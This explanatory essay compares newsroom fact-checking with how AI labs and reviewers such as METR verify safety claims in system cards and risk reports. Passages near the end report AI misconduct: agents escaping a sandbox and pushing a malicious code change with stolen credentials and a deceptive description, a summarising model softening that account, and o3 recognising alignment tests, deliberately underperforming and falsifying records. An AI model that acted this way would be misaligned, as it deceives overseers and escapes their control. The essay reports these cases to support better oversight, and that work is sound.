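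In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but doubted another of its conclusions, thinking it "plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold at the time". The two judgements are compatible because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the danger is high. A reader told only that METR agreed with Anthropic about the risk would miss the more important finding, which concerns the threshold.

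Anthropic moved closer to METR's view in the autumn, when it wrote in its IPO filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the unredacted text, thinks the company has already crossed it. Some of this disagreement arises because METR reviewed the models of mid-July, while Cotra was writing in November.

### How much of the evidence can readers check?

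METR estimates the speed-up in its longer assessment, published the same day. The main public measurement is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that Epoch AI uses to combine many benchmark scores. Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

This figure depends on how METR analysed the data. Other reasonable choices gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding models from every other developer lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' ability, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judges that progress has roughly doubled, though it would not be surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3.

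Readers can argue with all of this, because METR published the estimate along with the results that weaken it. They have much less basis for disputing its guess that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration because, according to Cotra, Anthropic redacted the reasons METR gave it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too.

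METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses in its opening summary that Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. It also included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, with algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures and forecasts among the subjects it could not. Readers can therefore see which arguments have no public support.

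Anthropic's stated reason for the redactions was to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a better reason than ordinary commercial secrecy, since a report warning that AI progress is speeding up should not help speed it up. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers can't tell which purpose a particular cut served.

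The redactions do more harm because much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to put it together. Readers therefore have to trust METR both to describe the evidence honestly and to interpret it soundly, and METR concedes that they must rely on its scientific judgement more than would be ideal.

### The dispute over independence

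Critics of these arrangements argue that labs get credit for independent scrutiny while keeping control of it. One critic of the August investigation blamed OpenAI rather than the investigators, and called for full editorial independence and the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash. The critic wanted the law to compel companies that refused such access after serious incidents. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, is more forgiving. He would have liked fewer redactions in the November assessment but accepts them if the assessment could not have happened without them, and he credits Anthropic for allowing the work. He also wants Congress to subpoena the company for the full report.

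If a lab vetoes a whole review, readers may never learn that it existed, whereas they know something is missing when a lab redacts a passage and the reviewer is allowed to disclose this. Reviews published subject to a veto are therefore a selected sample, and a run of favourable ones would prove little. Readers know that Anthropic did not use its veto in October only because the review was published.

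METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. One member of the team that assessed Anthropic had discussed a job with the company and turned down an offer. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. Such conflicts will probably recur, because the people best able to judge a lab's research are often people the lab would like to hire.

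METR and its defenders reply that it discloses these limits and that its access produces findings no outsider could reach. The second point is strong. Mowshowitz notes that someone using only public models could still argue that the pace of progress had not changed apart from one jump with the Mythos models. Scores from Anthropic's internal models ruled this out. Without METR's access, the difference between the public and private risk reports would also have stayed hidden.

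Disclosure is a weaker defence, because it helps readers judge how much to discount a conclusion but can't supply the missing evidence. METR's published criticism of Anthropic is better evidence that access has not made METR timid. METR (2026) reviewed the automated-research section of Anthropic's previous risk report, from February, and wrote: "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion." Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how its models were used. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before AI could do it entirely by itself. By November, that possibility had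 become METR's main finding.

Reviewers can also improve a lab's report before publication. In 2025 Anthropic gave METR drafts of a report on the risk of sabotage by its models, both with and without the planned redactions. METR (2025) followed up on the arguments and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation, which led to several revisions of both Anthropic's report and METR's review. METR also examined the redactions and judged them justified on balance. A magazine's fact-checker works with a writer's notes and draft in much the same way, except that METR also published its own assessment alongside the finished report.

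Preparing for a reviewer can help even before the reviewer reads anything. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the fourth break-in came to light while staff were gathering records for METR.

METR said the practices used in the 2025 review would not withstand a developer trying to game them. The reviewer mostly sees what the lab hands over, as *Der Spiegel*'s checker saw what Relotius gave him. Nothing suggests that Anthropic or OpenAI deceived METR. If one of them did, a review based on a single internal document would be very unlikely to reveal it, but one based on eleven weeks of interviews and raw data would have a better chance.

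In an earlier essay, *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that outside investigators should publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that other scientists can form their own views and rely less on the reviewer. Readers could then tell competent evaluators from poor ones, and labs would find it harder to get away with hiring friendly ones. Cotra was one of the August investigators, and wrote that anyone who reads the August report carefully can interpret it about as well as she can. The November assessment falls well short of this standard. Cotra wrote about it as an outside reader and could only report that her colleagues' reasons for the 80% figure were missing from it.

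She also thinks investigators should concentrate on producing new evidence. In her view it is too early to talk of verification, because labs' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to confirm or disprove. A claim such as "the risk is low" is that vague. But "not yet by a factor of 2" was precise enough for METR to check against the private report, and METR found something readers needed to know.

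### Anthropic's new terms

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. Anthropic says it is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and it wants evaluators to hold no equity in the company they examine. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices, and internal tool access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic can no longer veto their findings, but it can still require redactions within categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into them.

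Without a veto, Anthropic can't suppress an unwelcome review, which removes the worst feature of the October terms. The redaction rule is less of an improvement. If Anthropic interprets the categories broadly, METR can tell readers that the redactions removed important evidence, but it apparently can't appeal to anyone else.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to that of resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they supervise. Both involve desks on site and daily contact, but bank examiners represent a public authority, and a bank cannot ask them to leave because it dislikes their questions. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

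Better access also does not guarantee a good evaluation. Irene Solaiman, the chief policy officer of Hugging Face, said at a conference on the day of the announcement that reviewers need expertise in the systems they assess, and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. She added that repeating a test may require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. According to The Decoder, METR's requirements for a thorough investigation of an incident include running the models involved, reading complete records, interviewing staff, and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At Anthropic, METR had interviews and a lot of data, but Lorica notes that it did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

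### Commissioned inquiries and outside assessors in journalism

News organisations also choose who investigates them. *Rolling Stone*, CBS and *Der Spiegel* all did so, and *Der Spiegel* put two of its own editors on its commission, but all three inquiries were severe. A reviewer's conclusions can therefore have value even when the organisation under review invited the reviewer. METR looks more independent on paper than *Der Spiegel*'s commission did.

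The Columbia investigators had two advantages over METR. First, much of their evidence was outside *Rolling Stone*'s control. The most damaging evidence in their report came from Jackie's three friends, whom they could interview without the magazine's approval. Almost everything METR needed was inside Anthropic. Second, the Columbia investigators were doing a single investigation and didn't need *Rolling Stone* to invite them back, while METR hopes to return to the labs it criticises.

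The International Fact-Checking Network, which the journalism institute Poynter runs, has a more routine system. Fact-checking organisations can apply to sign its code of principles, which covers fairness, sources, funding, methods and corrections. The network assigns an outside assessor, often a journalism academic, who compares the applicant's published work and policies with the code. The network then decides whether to accept the applicant and publishes the assessment.

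This separates the reviewer from the organisation under review more cleanly than METR's engagements do, because the applicant does not choose the assessor. The assessor's job is also much easier, because a fact-checker's articles, sources and corrections policy are online, and little confidential information is needed to decide whether it meets the code. Approval means that the fact-checker follows certain practices, not that any particular fact-check is right. METR was trying to find out whether Anthropic's claims about its models were true, which required evidence that only Anthropic could provide.

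## Which newsroom practices could a lab adopt?

Most newsroom-style checking would have to happen inside the lab, because its staff, unlike outside reviewers, can open any test log before the system card is published. A lab could adopt six newsroom practices: notes linking every claim to its data, a checker who can hold back a sentence, a conversation with whoever ran the test, records of where results came from, a way to raise objections above the line manager, and a corrections policy.

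### Checking one sentence

In a hypothetical example, a lab is about to release a model, and the draft system card contains the sentence "The model refuses 99% of dangerous requests." A note in the margin points to the test log. The checker finds in the log that the model refused 198 of 200 requests, so the percentage is right. But the lab ran the test on a checkpoint three weeks older than the one it plans to release, so the checker takes some questions to the engineer who ran the test.

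| The checker's question | The engineer's answer | Change to the sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Has anyone repeated the test on the release version? | No | State which version the lab tested |
| What were the "dangerous requests"? | Requests for help with chemical or biological weapons, in English, one message each | Describe them |
| Were the separate safety filters on? | Yes | Mention the filters |
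| Who decided what counted as a refusal? | An AI grader, and the engineer read all 200 answers | None, but the methods section should explain this |
| Were the 200 requests really different? | Yes, experts wrote each one separately | None |

The last question affects the statistics. If the engineer had reworded 20 requests ten times each, the test would contain much less information than 200 separate requests. Even with separate requests, 2 failures in 200 are compatible with a fairly wide range of true failure rates. The Wilson interval, a standard formula for proportions, has these limits:

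(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Here *p* is the observed failure rate (0.01), *n* is the number of requests (200), and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. The interval runs from about 0.3% to 3.6%. (A more cautious method, the exact interval, gives 0.1% to 3.6%.)

After checking, the sentence reads, "An earlier checkpoint, with safety filters on, refused 198 of 200 single-message English requests for help with chemical or biological weapons (failure rate 1%, 95% interval 0.3% to 3.6%). We have not repeated this test on the released model."

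The new wording is longer and much less impressive, so someone will probably want to restore the original. The lab could instead test the released model, but 200 requests would be too few to support the original claim. To show with 95% confidence that the model fails less than 1% of the time, the lab would need about 300 requests with no failures, or about 630 with two.

### Notes that link each claim to its data

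The checker found the problem quickly because notes in the draft showed where to look. Authors at a lab would add similar notes as they write, listing the test run, file and line that support each claim. The note has to identify the run because a number can be a real result but come from a different run than the one the claim describes.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, measured how often AI agents misattribute real numbers in the research papers they write. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed figures. Nobody has measured the rate in system cards, and human authors may do better, but Anthropic's card for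 Mythos Preview contained an error of this kind, a real quotation from the wrong model.

Google Cloud researchers have built evidence notes into an AI system that writes research papers (Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026, *ScientistOne*). The system first writes a summary in which every factual claim has a tag pointing to a log line, a score or a cited paper. A program confirms that each tagged item exists and that the main score is right. A language model then looks for exaggeration and unfair comparisons, and the system rewrites or drops the claims that fail. It checks again after writing the full text, because paraphrasing can introduce new errors. In the researchers' own audit, all 12 of the scores they checked in the system's papers held up, compared with 42% of those from the worst of four rival systems.

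ScientistOne removes the tags from the finished paper. A lab should keep a tagged copy, because staff would need it to answer readers' questions or to find every sentence that depends on a faulty test.

Checkers also need a way to mark claims they could not settle. *FactReview* (2026), which describes a system for reviewing scientific papers, uses four labels: Supported, Flawed, Questioned and Unverified. Alfaqeeh and colleagues show why "unverified" should be separate from "flawed". Their strict tracing program certified about a quarter of the claims it examined, and human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 certifications. But they could also trace most of the claims the program had not certified. A lab that deleted every sentence its software couldn't trace would lose many true ones.

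Writing a note takes perhaps a minute while the author has the file open. Checking the claim takes longer. If a 240-page card has 1,000 claims worth checking and each takes 20 minutes, as *Der Spiegel*'s coffee claim did, the checking takes about 330 hours, or two weeks' work for four people. A large lab can easily afford the salaries, but may not have two weeks between the last tests and the launch. Checkers would have to start while the tests were still running and check the most serious claims first.

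### A checker who can hold a sentence back

The checker should work outside both the team that built the model and the communications team, since both want the launch to go well. Anthropic tried something close to this for its 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models. It brought in its Alignment Stress-Testing Team, whose job is to look for ways the company's safety measures could fail. According to an Anthropic speaker in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, the team had the same information as the report's authors and was told to "fact check everything". It did its own analysis and wrote a critique that disputed some of the framing but agreed with the conclusion.

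Anthropic published the critique alongside the report, so outsiders can read the objections and the result. But it also wrote that the authors did not endorse every concern, and that it had chosen to publish without waiting for everyone to agree. Although the team could object publicly, it apparently had no power to keep a sentence out of the report.

That is a sensible way to handle a disagreement about how likely sabotage is, but not a wrong number, which somebody should simply fix. A checker's veto could therefore cover only factual statements. A disputed sentence would stay out until the author supplied evidence or accepted weaker wording, and an executive who overruled the checker would have to put the reason in writing.

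This veto need not delay a launch, because the lab can publish the card without the sentence. But if the decision to release the model depends on a sentence nobody can support, the launch should wait. A checker with this veto would probably have caught the reversed chart label in the Mythos Preview card and could have blocked the July statement about what Claude "believed".

One generalist could not do all of this. At *Der Spiegel*, according to Janssen, the section that specialises in the subject gives complex passages a second check. A lab's checker might be good at statistics but unable to tell whether a virology test resembles real laboratory work, and would need a biologist from outside the team that designed the test to judge that.

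The checker should also speak to the people who ran the test, much as magazine checkers call a writer's sources. The testers may know things that the section's author doesn't, such as that some runs crashed, that somebody changed the instructions halfway through, or that the grader counted blank answers as refusals.

METR's follow-up questions during its review of the 2025 sabotage report helped Anthropic notice internal miscommunications about how Anthropic's training methods might make the chain of thought harder to monitor. Someone who only compared the draft with the logs could easily have missed them. For a later report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR (2026).

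Interviewing the testers might take an hour for each important evaluation, at a time when they are very busy. Testers can also be defensive about their work, so the checker should have the log open during the interview.

### Tying a result to a model

In April 2025 Meta launched a model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement included a score of 1417 from LMArena, a website that ranks models by showing people two anonymous answers and asking which they prefer. Meta attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", which was different from the version people could download.

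LMArena responded that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the ranked model to appeal to human voters, and promised to change its own rules. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, reproduces the statement. LMArena then added the version Meta had released, which ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder (2025). Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks (reported in The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*).

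Meta's sentence was literally true, and a checker who compared it with the test log would have found no discrepancy. It would have been more useful to check whether readers would get the version in the log. A popularity score matters fairly little, but if a lab made the same substitution in a refusal test, the public could get a less safe model than the card describes.

A provenance record would make that question easy to answer. The lab's testing software would save it automatically for every run, with these contents:

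- a hash of the checkpoint, which identifies it exactly;
- the prompts, the safeguards and the settings;
- the number of attempts;
- the grader and the version of the code;
- the complete log.

Engineers would have to build this once, and the lab would then pay for storage. Part of the record could go straight into the system card. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard to fill the gaps that the audit of developers' claims found.

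The lab could show that nobody had later altered a record by calculating a hash of it, as Content Credentials do for photographs, and depositing the hash with an outsider on the day of the test. The hash would not reveal the test questions, so this would work even for research on biological weapons. If someone later disputed the result, a reviewer with confidential access could recalculate the hash from the record and compare it with the deposited one. But the lab could still run a test ten times and report only the best run. To prevent this, it would have to register each run before starting it, so that others could notice a missing result.

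The record could also name the wrong checkpoint. Rerunning the test to check is difficult because small rounding differences between computers can change a model's answer. In one experiment, 1,000 runs of the same prompt gave 80 different answers, even though the software always chose the most probable token. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that works despite these differences.

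When a model writes, it gives every possible next token a score. The software adds random noise to the scores and picks the token with the highest total. The noise comes from a starting number called a seed, so a verifier who has the seed and a trusted copy of the model can recreate it. For each token in the log, the verifier calculates

δ = (ℓ(*v*) + *T*·*g*(*v*)) − (ℓ(*c*) + *T*·*g*(*c*))

where ℓ is the model's score, *g* is the noise, *T* is the setting that controls randomness, *v* is the token the verifier would have picked, and *c* is the token in the log. If the two tokens are the same, δ is zero. With the right model, more than 98% of tokens match, and the rest usually differ only slightly. The verifier averages δ over many tokens and compares the result with the average from runs known to be honest. In the researchers' tests, 300 tokens were enough to distinguish a model almost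 perfectly from a compressed copy of itself.

Outsiders can do this for models that anyone can download. For Claude or GPT, only the lab's own checker or a reviewer with access to the model could do it. Zero-knowledge proofs could remove this limit by letting a lab prove which model produced an answer without revealing the model, but they are far too slow at present. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate of about 18 days to prove one 2,000-token answer from a fairly small, older model.

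Customers face a similar problem after release, when they use a model through another company's service. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Llama models gave outputs that did not statistically match those of the original models. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) identifies a model by how often it chooses each available tool. The method detected every substitution in 630 pairs of checkpoints, but it wrongly flagged 7% of honest services when the provider had added its own instructions. A customer would therefore need more evidence before accusing a provider.

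*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses a more ambitious arrangement. An auditor would obtain a certificate for the exact system it had examined and put the certificate in a public registry. Users could then confirm that they were using that same system.

### What AI models catch, and what they soften

Labs can also use AI models to check drafts at little cost. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best model, GPT-5.5, caught 71 of them for about 30 cents a paper. The systems he tried caught 93 between them, because they missed different errors.

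In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) tested a checker based on the older GPT-5 on published AI papers. They reviewed 316 mistakes it reported and agreed that 83% were real. One paper, for example, had given its dataset's size as 100 times the real figure. In a second experiment, the checker found only 60% of the errors the researchers had planted, and did better with formulas than with prose. Today's models would probably do better in both experiments.

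The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's experiment were all omissions. For example, he had removed one paper's statement that all measures had been reported, and none of the systems flagged its absence. This is a serious weakness when checking safety claims, which often mislead by leaving something out. In the invented example, the missing words were "an earlier checkpoint", and nothing on the card would indicate to an AI model reading it alone that anything was missing.

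A model that also had the log could find the mismatch, especially if the draft included a note on where to look. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six leading models questions about invented financial documents. The models first received only the documents that contained the answer, then a folder that also held many irrelevant ones. With the full folder, accuracy fell by 4 to 18 percentage points, and the cost of each correct answer rose by up to seven times. Sánchez warns that some of the paper's conclusions depend on how the answers were graded. Still, his tables are a good example for a lab to follow. Under one of them, he names the script that calculated the figures and the only data file it reads.

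The price of 30 cents also leaves out the time someone at the lab would need to read all the comments. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on Litvak's ten papers, about 51 per paper, and he did not measure how many were wrong.

AI checkers can also be too generous. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues gave a language model the same evidence as their strict tracing program, it recognised more of the valid claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Results also vary between AI judges. On a sample of 30 papers, a second judge that used a different model and different software passed twice as many as the first.

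The August investigation at OpenAI is the clearest warning. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 records of AI agents' actions and reasoning, many of them millions of tokens long. They relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, using roughly $400,000 worth of free credits. They could not have done the work in the time available without it, but it made mistakes that they didn't notice for a while. It missed a large amount of data for one early chart, and in another case it made up differences between two datasets.

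GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change to Hugging Face, with an innocent-looking description. The copy of GPT-5.6 Sol that summarised this did not make clear that the change was malicious and the description deceptive. A second copy, asked to review the episode, suggested that the first copy might have exaggerated the problem, because other agents had approved the change. The investigators found no sign that either copy was lying. But other copies of GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, and the investigators were not confident they would have detected a lie.

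A lab can therefore let AI models check numbers against files, recalculate percentages and look for charts that contradict the text. It should be much more careful with AI summaries of what another model did and why. If the lab intends to publish a claim from such a summary, a human checker should read the original passages behind it.

### A route for objections

An engineer may know that a sentence exaggerates the results of her own test, but she needs someone to tell other than the manager who approved it. Labs already have some channels for this. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, after a public dispute over its non-disclosure agreements, and Anthropic was expected to be the second major lab to publish one. In early 2026 Anthropic added more ways to report suspected breaches of its Responsible Scaling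 Policy and let employees make informal inquiries. These inquiries are useful because an employee can ask whether a sentence is a problem without accusing a colleague.

The whistleblowing group AIWI points out that Anthropic's reporting policy, as first published, covered only breaches of the safety policy and left other misconduct to policies that were not public. A lab could fix this by adding inaccurate safety claims to what staff can report. Someone outside the author's chain of command would have to rule on each report in writing within, say, five working days. The BBC's advisers could raise concerns with its leaders, but no such deadline applied.

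Such a rule would have few drawbacks apart from the time spent on mistaken complaints. It would be most useful for catching errors that an insider can recognise but that don't show up in the documents.

### Grades of correction

Anthropic's changelogs list corrections to a wrong model name and a wrong risk rating in much the same way. A corrections policy could set out what each kind of error requires.

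| Grade | Example | What the lab would do |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A wrong model name on a chart | Fix it and log the old and new wording |
| Factual error | A quotation from the wrong model | Also mark the corrected passage |
| Error affecting a safety conclusion | "Low" risk printed instead of "very low" | Also put a notice at the top and tell outside reviewers |
| Withdrawn conclusion | The July verdict on the break-ins | Also explain the cause, and keep the old text online with a warning |

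The grade should depend on whether the error could change a reader's decision, because even a one-word error, like the one in the risk rating, could do that. Authors will be tempted to grade their own mistakes too low, so someone in a role like a standards editor's should set the grade. This might be part-time work for one person.

The policy should also require a public archive of every version, which would cost almost nothing. Anthropic already promises to log each change to its Responsible Scaling Policy on a public page and in the document itself, and it could do the same for system cards. These measures would not prevent errors, but fewer people would keep relying on an error after the lab had found it. The lab could also use a record of causes to identify the mistakes it keeps making.

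### Would internal audit do the job better?

In *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, Schuett (2023) proposes a different kind of check, an internal audit department, which is standard at banks and other listed companies. It examines whether the company's risk management works, and it reports to the board of directors instead of the executives. Many board members work part-time and depend for information on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. Under Schuett's proposal, the chief risk officer would tell the board how large the risks are, and the head of audit would tell it how far to trust that assessment.

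At an AI lab, auditors would examine how staff choose evaluations, to find dangers that nobody is testing for. They would question interpretations of test results, because researchers who want to release a model may play down worrying ones. They would also use interviews and documents to find out whether staff follow the intent of the safety framework or only its formal requirements. Schuett suggests that whistleblowers could take concerns to the auditors. When he wrote, none of the leading developers seemed to have an audit department of this kind.

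Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) compare ways to set up internal audits in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*. Audits of the models give the most direct evidence about dangerous abilities, but they cost the most, interfere most with releases and go out of date fastest. Audits of how a company makes decisions are cheaper and stay useful for longer. They see advantages in having an in-house head of audit who brings in outside specialists, which makes it easier to control who sees sensitive information.

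The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives labs a reason to consider this. Companies that sign it must make someone responsible for assessing whether their risk management is adequate and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body, but they can choose who does the work.

An auditor and a checking desk would notice different things about the invented 99% claim.

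| | Checking desk | Internal audit |
|---|---|---|
| What it examines | Sentences in a document | The process behind the document |
| When | Before publication | On a schedule, or after a problem |
| Who receives the findings | The authors and a standards editor | The board |
| Finding in the invented example | This result comes from an earlier checkpoint | Nobody compares tested checkpoints with released ones |

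An auditor could approve a lab's whole evaluation process without checking the system card, while a checker who verified every sentence in the card could still miss that the lab had never tested for an important danger. A desk is also better than an annual audit at catching errors in print because of its timing. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models appear about every 110 days, so a lab releasing at that pace would publish about three system cards between annual audits.

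*Der Spiegel* had a large checking department but apparently nobody who regularly tested how well it worked. Anyone comparing a sample from each checker would have noticed the manuscripts that Relotius's checker returned almost unmarked. An auditor at a lab could similarly trace 50 random claims from each published card back to the data. If the auditor found no errors in 50 claims, the true error rate could still be as high as about 6%, but these audits would soon expose a checker who had stopped checking.

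Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before it released GPT-4, and he thinks auditors would plausibly have found flaws that delayed the release by further weeks or months. A checking desk should cause less delay, because cutting a sentence is quicker than repeating a risk assessment, so a lab that has neither should probably start with the desk.

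He also warns that few people know both AI and auditing, and that senior managers can find informal ways to influence supposedly independent auditors. A checking desk would be open to the same influence, since the lab pays its staff and the desk's findings will often be unwelcome just before a launch. The board could reduce this pressure by keeping for itself the power to appoint and dismiss the head of the desk. Otherwise an executive who dislikes a correction could replace the person who insisted on it.

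## Where does the comparison with newsrooms break down?

A lab that adopted all of these practices would still differ from a magazine. It makes predictions, it sells the product it is assessing, and libel law does not cover what it says about its own models. It also holds most of the evidence, and this lack of outside evidence weakens the comparison most.

### Past events and future behaviour

Most facts in a magazine article concern the past. World trade in raw coffee was worth $13.6 billion in 2007, and later events can't change that. Someone who reads a system card usually wants to know how the model will behave next month, in response to requests nobody has written yet.

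A test result is also a fact about the past, and a checker can confirm it, but even a perfect score doesn't rule out many future failures. If a model passes all of 1,000 independent tests, the usual upper limit on its true failure rate is 3 divided by the number of tests, or about 0.3%. That would mean 3,000 failures in a million similar uses. (A model with that failure rate would still have a 5% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05.) To lower that limit to one failure in a million, the lab would need about three million tests without a failure.

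The tests also don't measure how the model handles kinds of requests they leave out. Suppose 10,000 of the million requests are in a language or format the lab never tested, and the model fails on a tenth of those. It would fail 1,000 times, and the lab would still have its perfect score. Attackers make the problem worse because they look for whatever the lab didn't test.

A safety claim can also become false after publication even if nobody made a mistake. If someone finds a new way around a safeguard, a claim that the safeguard stops every known attack is out of date, so the lab has to keep watching for new attacks.

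Newsrooms have some experience with predictions, since they publish election forecasts. A checker can't confirm that a candidate has a 70% chance of winning, but she can confirm the polls, redo the calculation and check whether the reporter states how often such forecasts are wrong. A lab's checker could treat a safety forecast the same way. The desk would then vouch for the lab's findings and how carefully it generalised from them, but not for the model's safety. A lab that advertised its system card as "fact-checked" would have to make that limit clear.

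### Models that recognise a test

When a newsroom checks the price of coffee, the checking doesn't change the price, but a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), Schoen of Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI followed OpenAI's o3 model through a stage of training meant to improve its abilities. They looked at alignment tests, which are designed to reveal misconduct. The share of these tests in which o3 wrote that it was being tested for alignment rose from 2% to 20.6% during the training, which itself included no such tests. Earlier experiments had found that this awareness affected how often o3 misbehaved.

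If a model always behaved well in tests it recognised, and it recognised 206 out of 1,000, only the other 794 would be evidence of its ordinary conduct. The upper limit on its failure rate would rise from about 0.3% to 0.38%. This small increase assumes the model recognises tests at random. The scenarios most likely to elicit misconduct may also be the most contrived, and so the easiest to recognise. The 20.6% also includes only the cases in which o3 expressed suspicion in words.

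Recognising a test does not always make a model look better. In one test, the researchers told o3 that a high score would prevent its release. It deliberately did badly in 1.7% of runs at the end of this training stage, and the released model did so in 10.8%. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, misconduct fell from 95.2% to 0.7% over the same period, and written reasoning about graders and monitors fell from 54.9% to 2.7%. The model may have learned to be honest, or to leave such reasoning out of its chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya are still working on a way to tell which.

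The o3 model is old, but such reasoning reportedly also increased in more recent training runs. A lab's checker should therefore ask whether the model showed signs of recognising the test, and whether the result changes when test runs with those signs are excluded. The lab could also build tests from real users' requests to make them harder to recognise, much as restaurant critics book under false names. If nobody knows how the model would have behaved unobserved, the checker can insist that the lab disclose this in the system card. Newsroom methods can't do more than that, because a draft can match the test log perfectly even when the log is a poor guide to how the model behaves in use.

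### Checking a product the company sells

When the BBC investigated whether soldiers had shot two women and two children in Cameroon or somewhere else, it wasn't selling anything that depended on the answer. A lab that checks its own system card is assessing a product it wants to release, often by a particular date. The lab also writes its safety framework, interprets it, and tells the public whether it complied.

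Newsrooms do badly in the same position. CBS defended its story about the Bush memos for 12 days, and BBC News executives defended the editing of the Trump speech to the BBC's own standards committee.

Commercial pressure can distort reporting about other people too. After the 2020 American presidential election, Fox News broadcast false claims that Dominion Voting Systems, a voting machine maker, had helped rig the result. Dominion's lawsuit revealed internal messages in which Fox hosts and executives dismissed the claims and worried about losing viewers to Newsmax, a smaller rival.

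A lab can benefit from making its model sound dangerous. A model that can break into a well-defended network is alarming, but it is also an impressive product to offer a security company. A checker should therefore not assume that a frightening claim is accurate just because it seems to go against the lab's interests.

The difference is mainly one of degree. A newsroom has to investigate itself now and then, while a lab's commercial interests affect nearly every page of a system card. *Rolling Stone* and CBS each brought in outsiders after a scandal, but a lab needs them routinely. An in-house desk would still be useful for catching wrong numbers and exaggerated sentences, as long as readers don't mistake it for an independent judge of whether the model should be released.

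### Evidence that only the lab has

Many of the newsroom errors described earlier came to light because outsiders had their own evidence. A reader found mistakes in one of Relotius's stories using Google, and Marco Di Lauro recognised his own photograph on the BBC's website. Neither needed the publisher's permission. But when a lab reports testing a model it has not released, rivals cannot repeat the test, and the lab may also withhold the questions and answers as dangerous or commercially secret.

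Outsiders occasionally have evidence about a lab's models, but only when a failure harms someone who notices it. Hugging Face, for example, detected and stopped the July break-in by OpenAI's models days before OpenAI traced the attack to its own testing, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED also reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were then the only leading developers to have disclosed that a model had escaped containment. Other companies may have had no such incidents, or may have kept quiet about them.

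Even governments can struggle to get the evidence. In September 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, served a subpoena on OpenAI, and in November he sued the company. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI admitted losing control of its AI agents more than 80 times during testing. It also alleges that the company refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about and supplied mostly public information, blog posts and redacted messages. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office.

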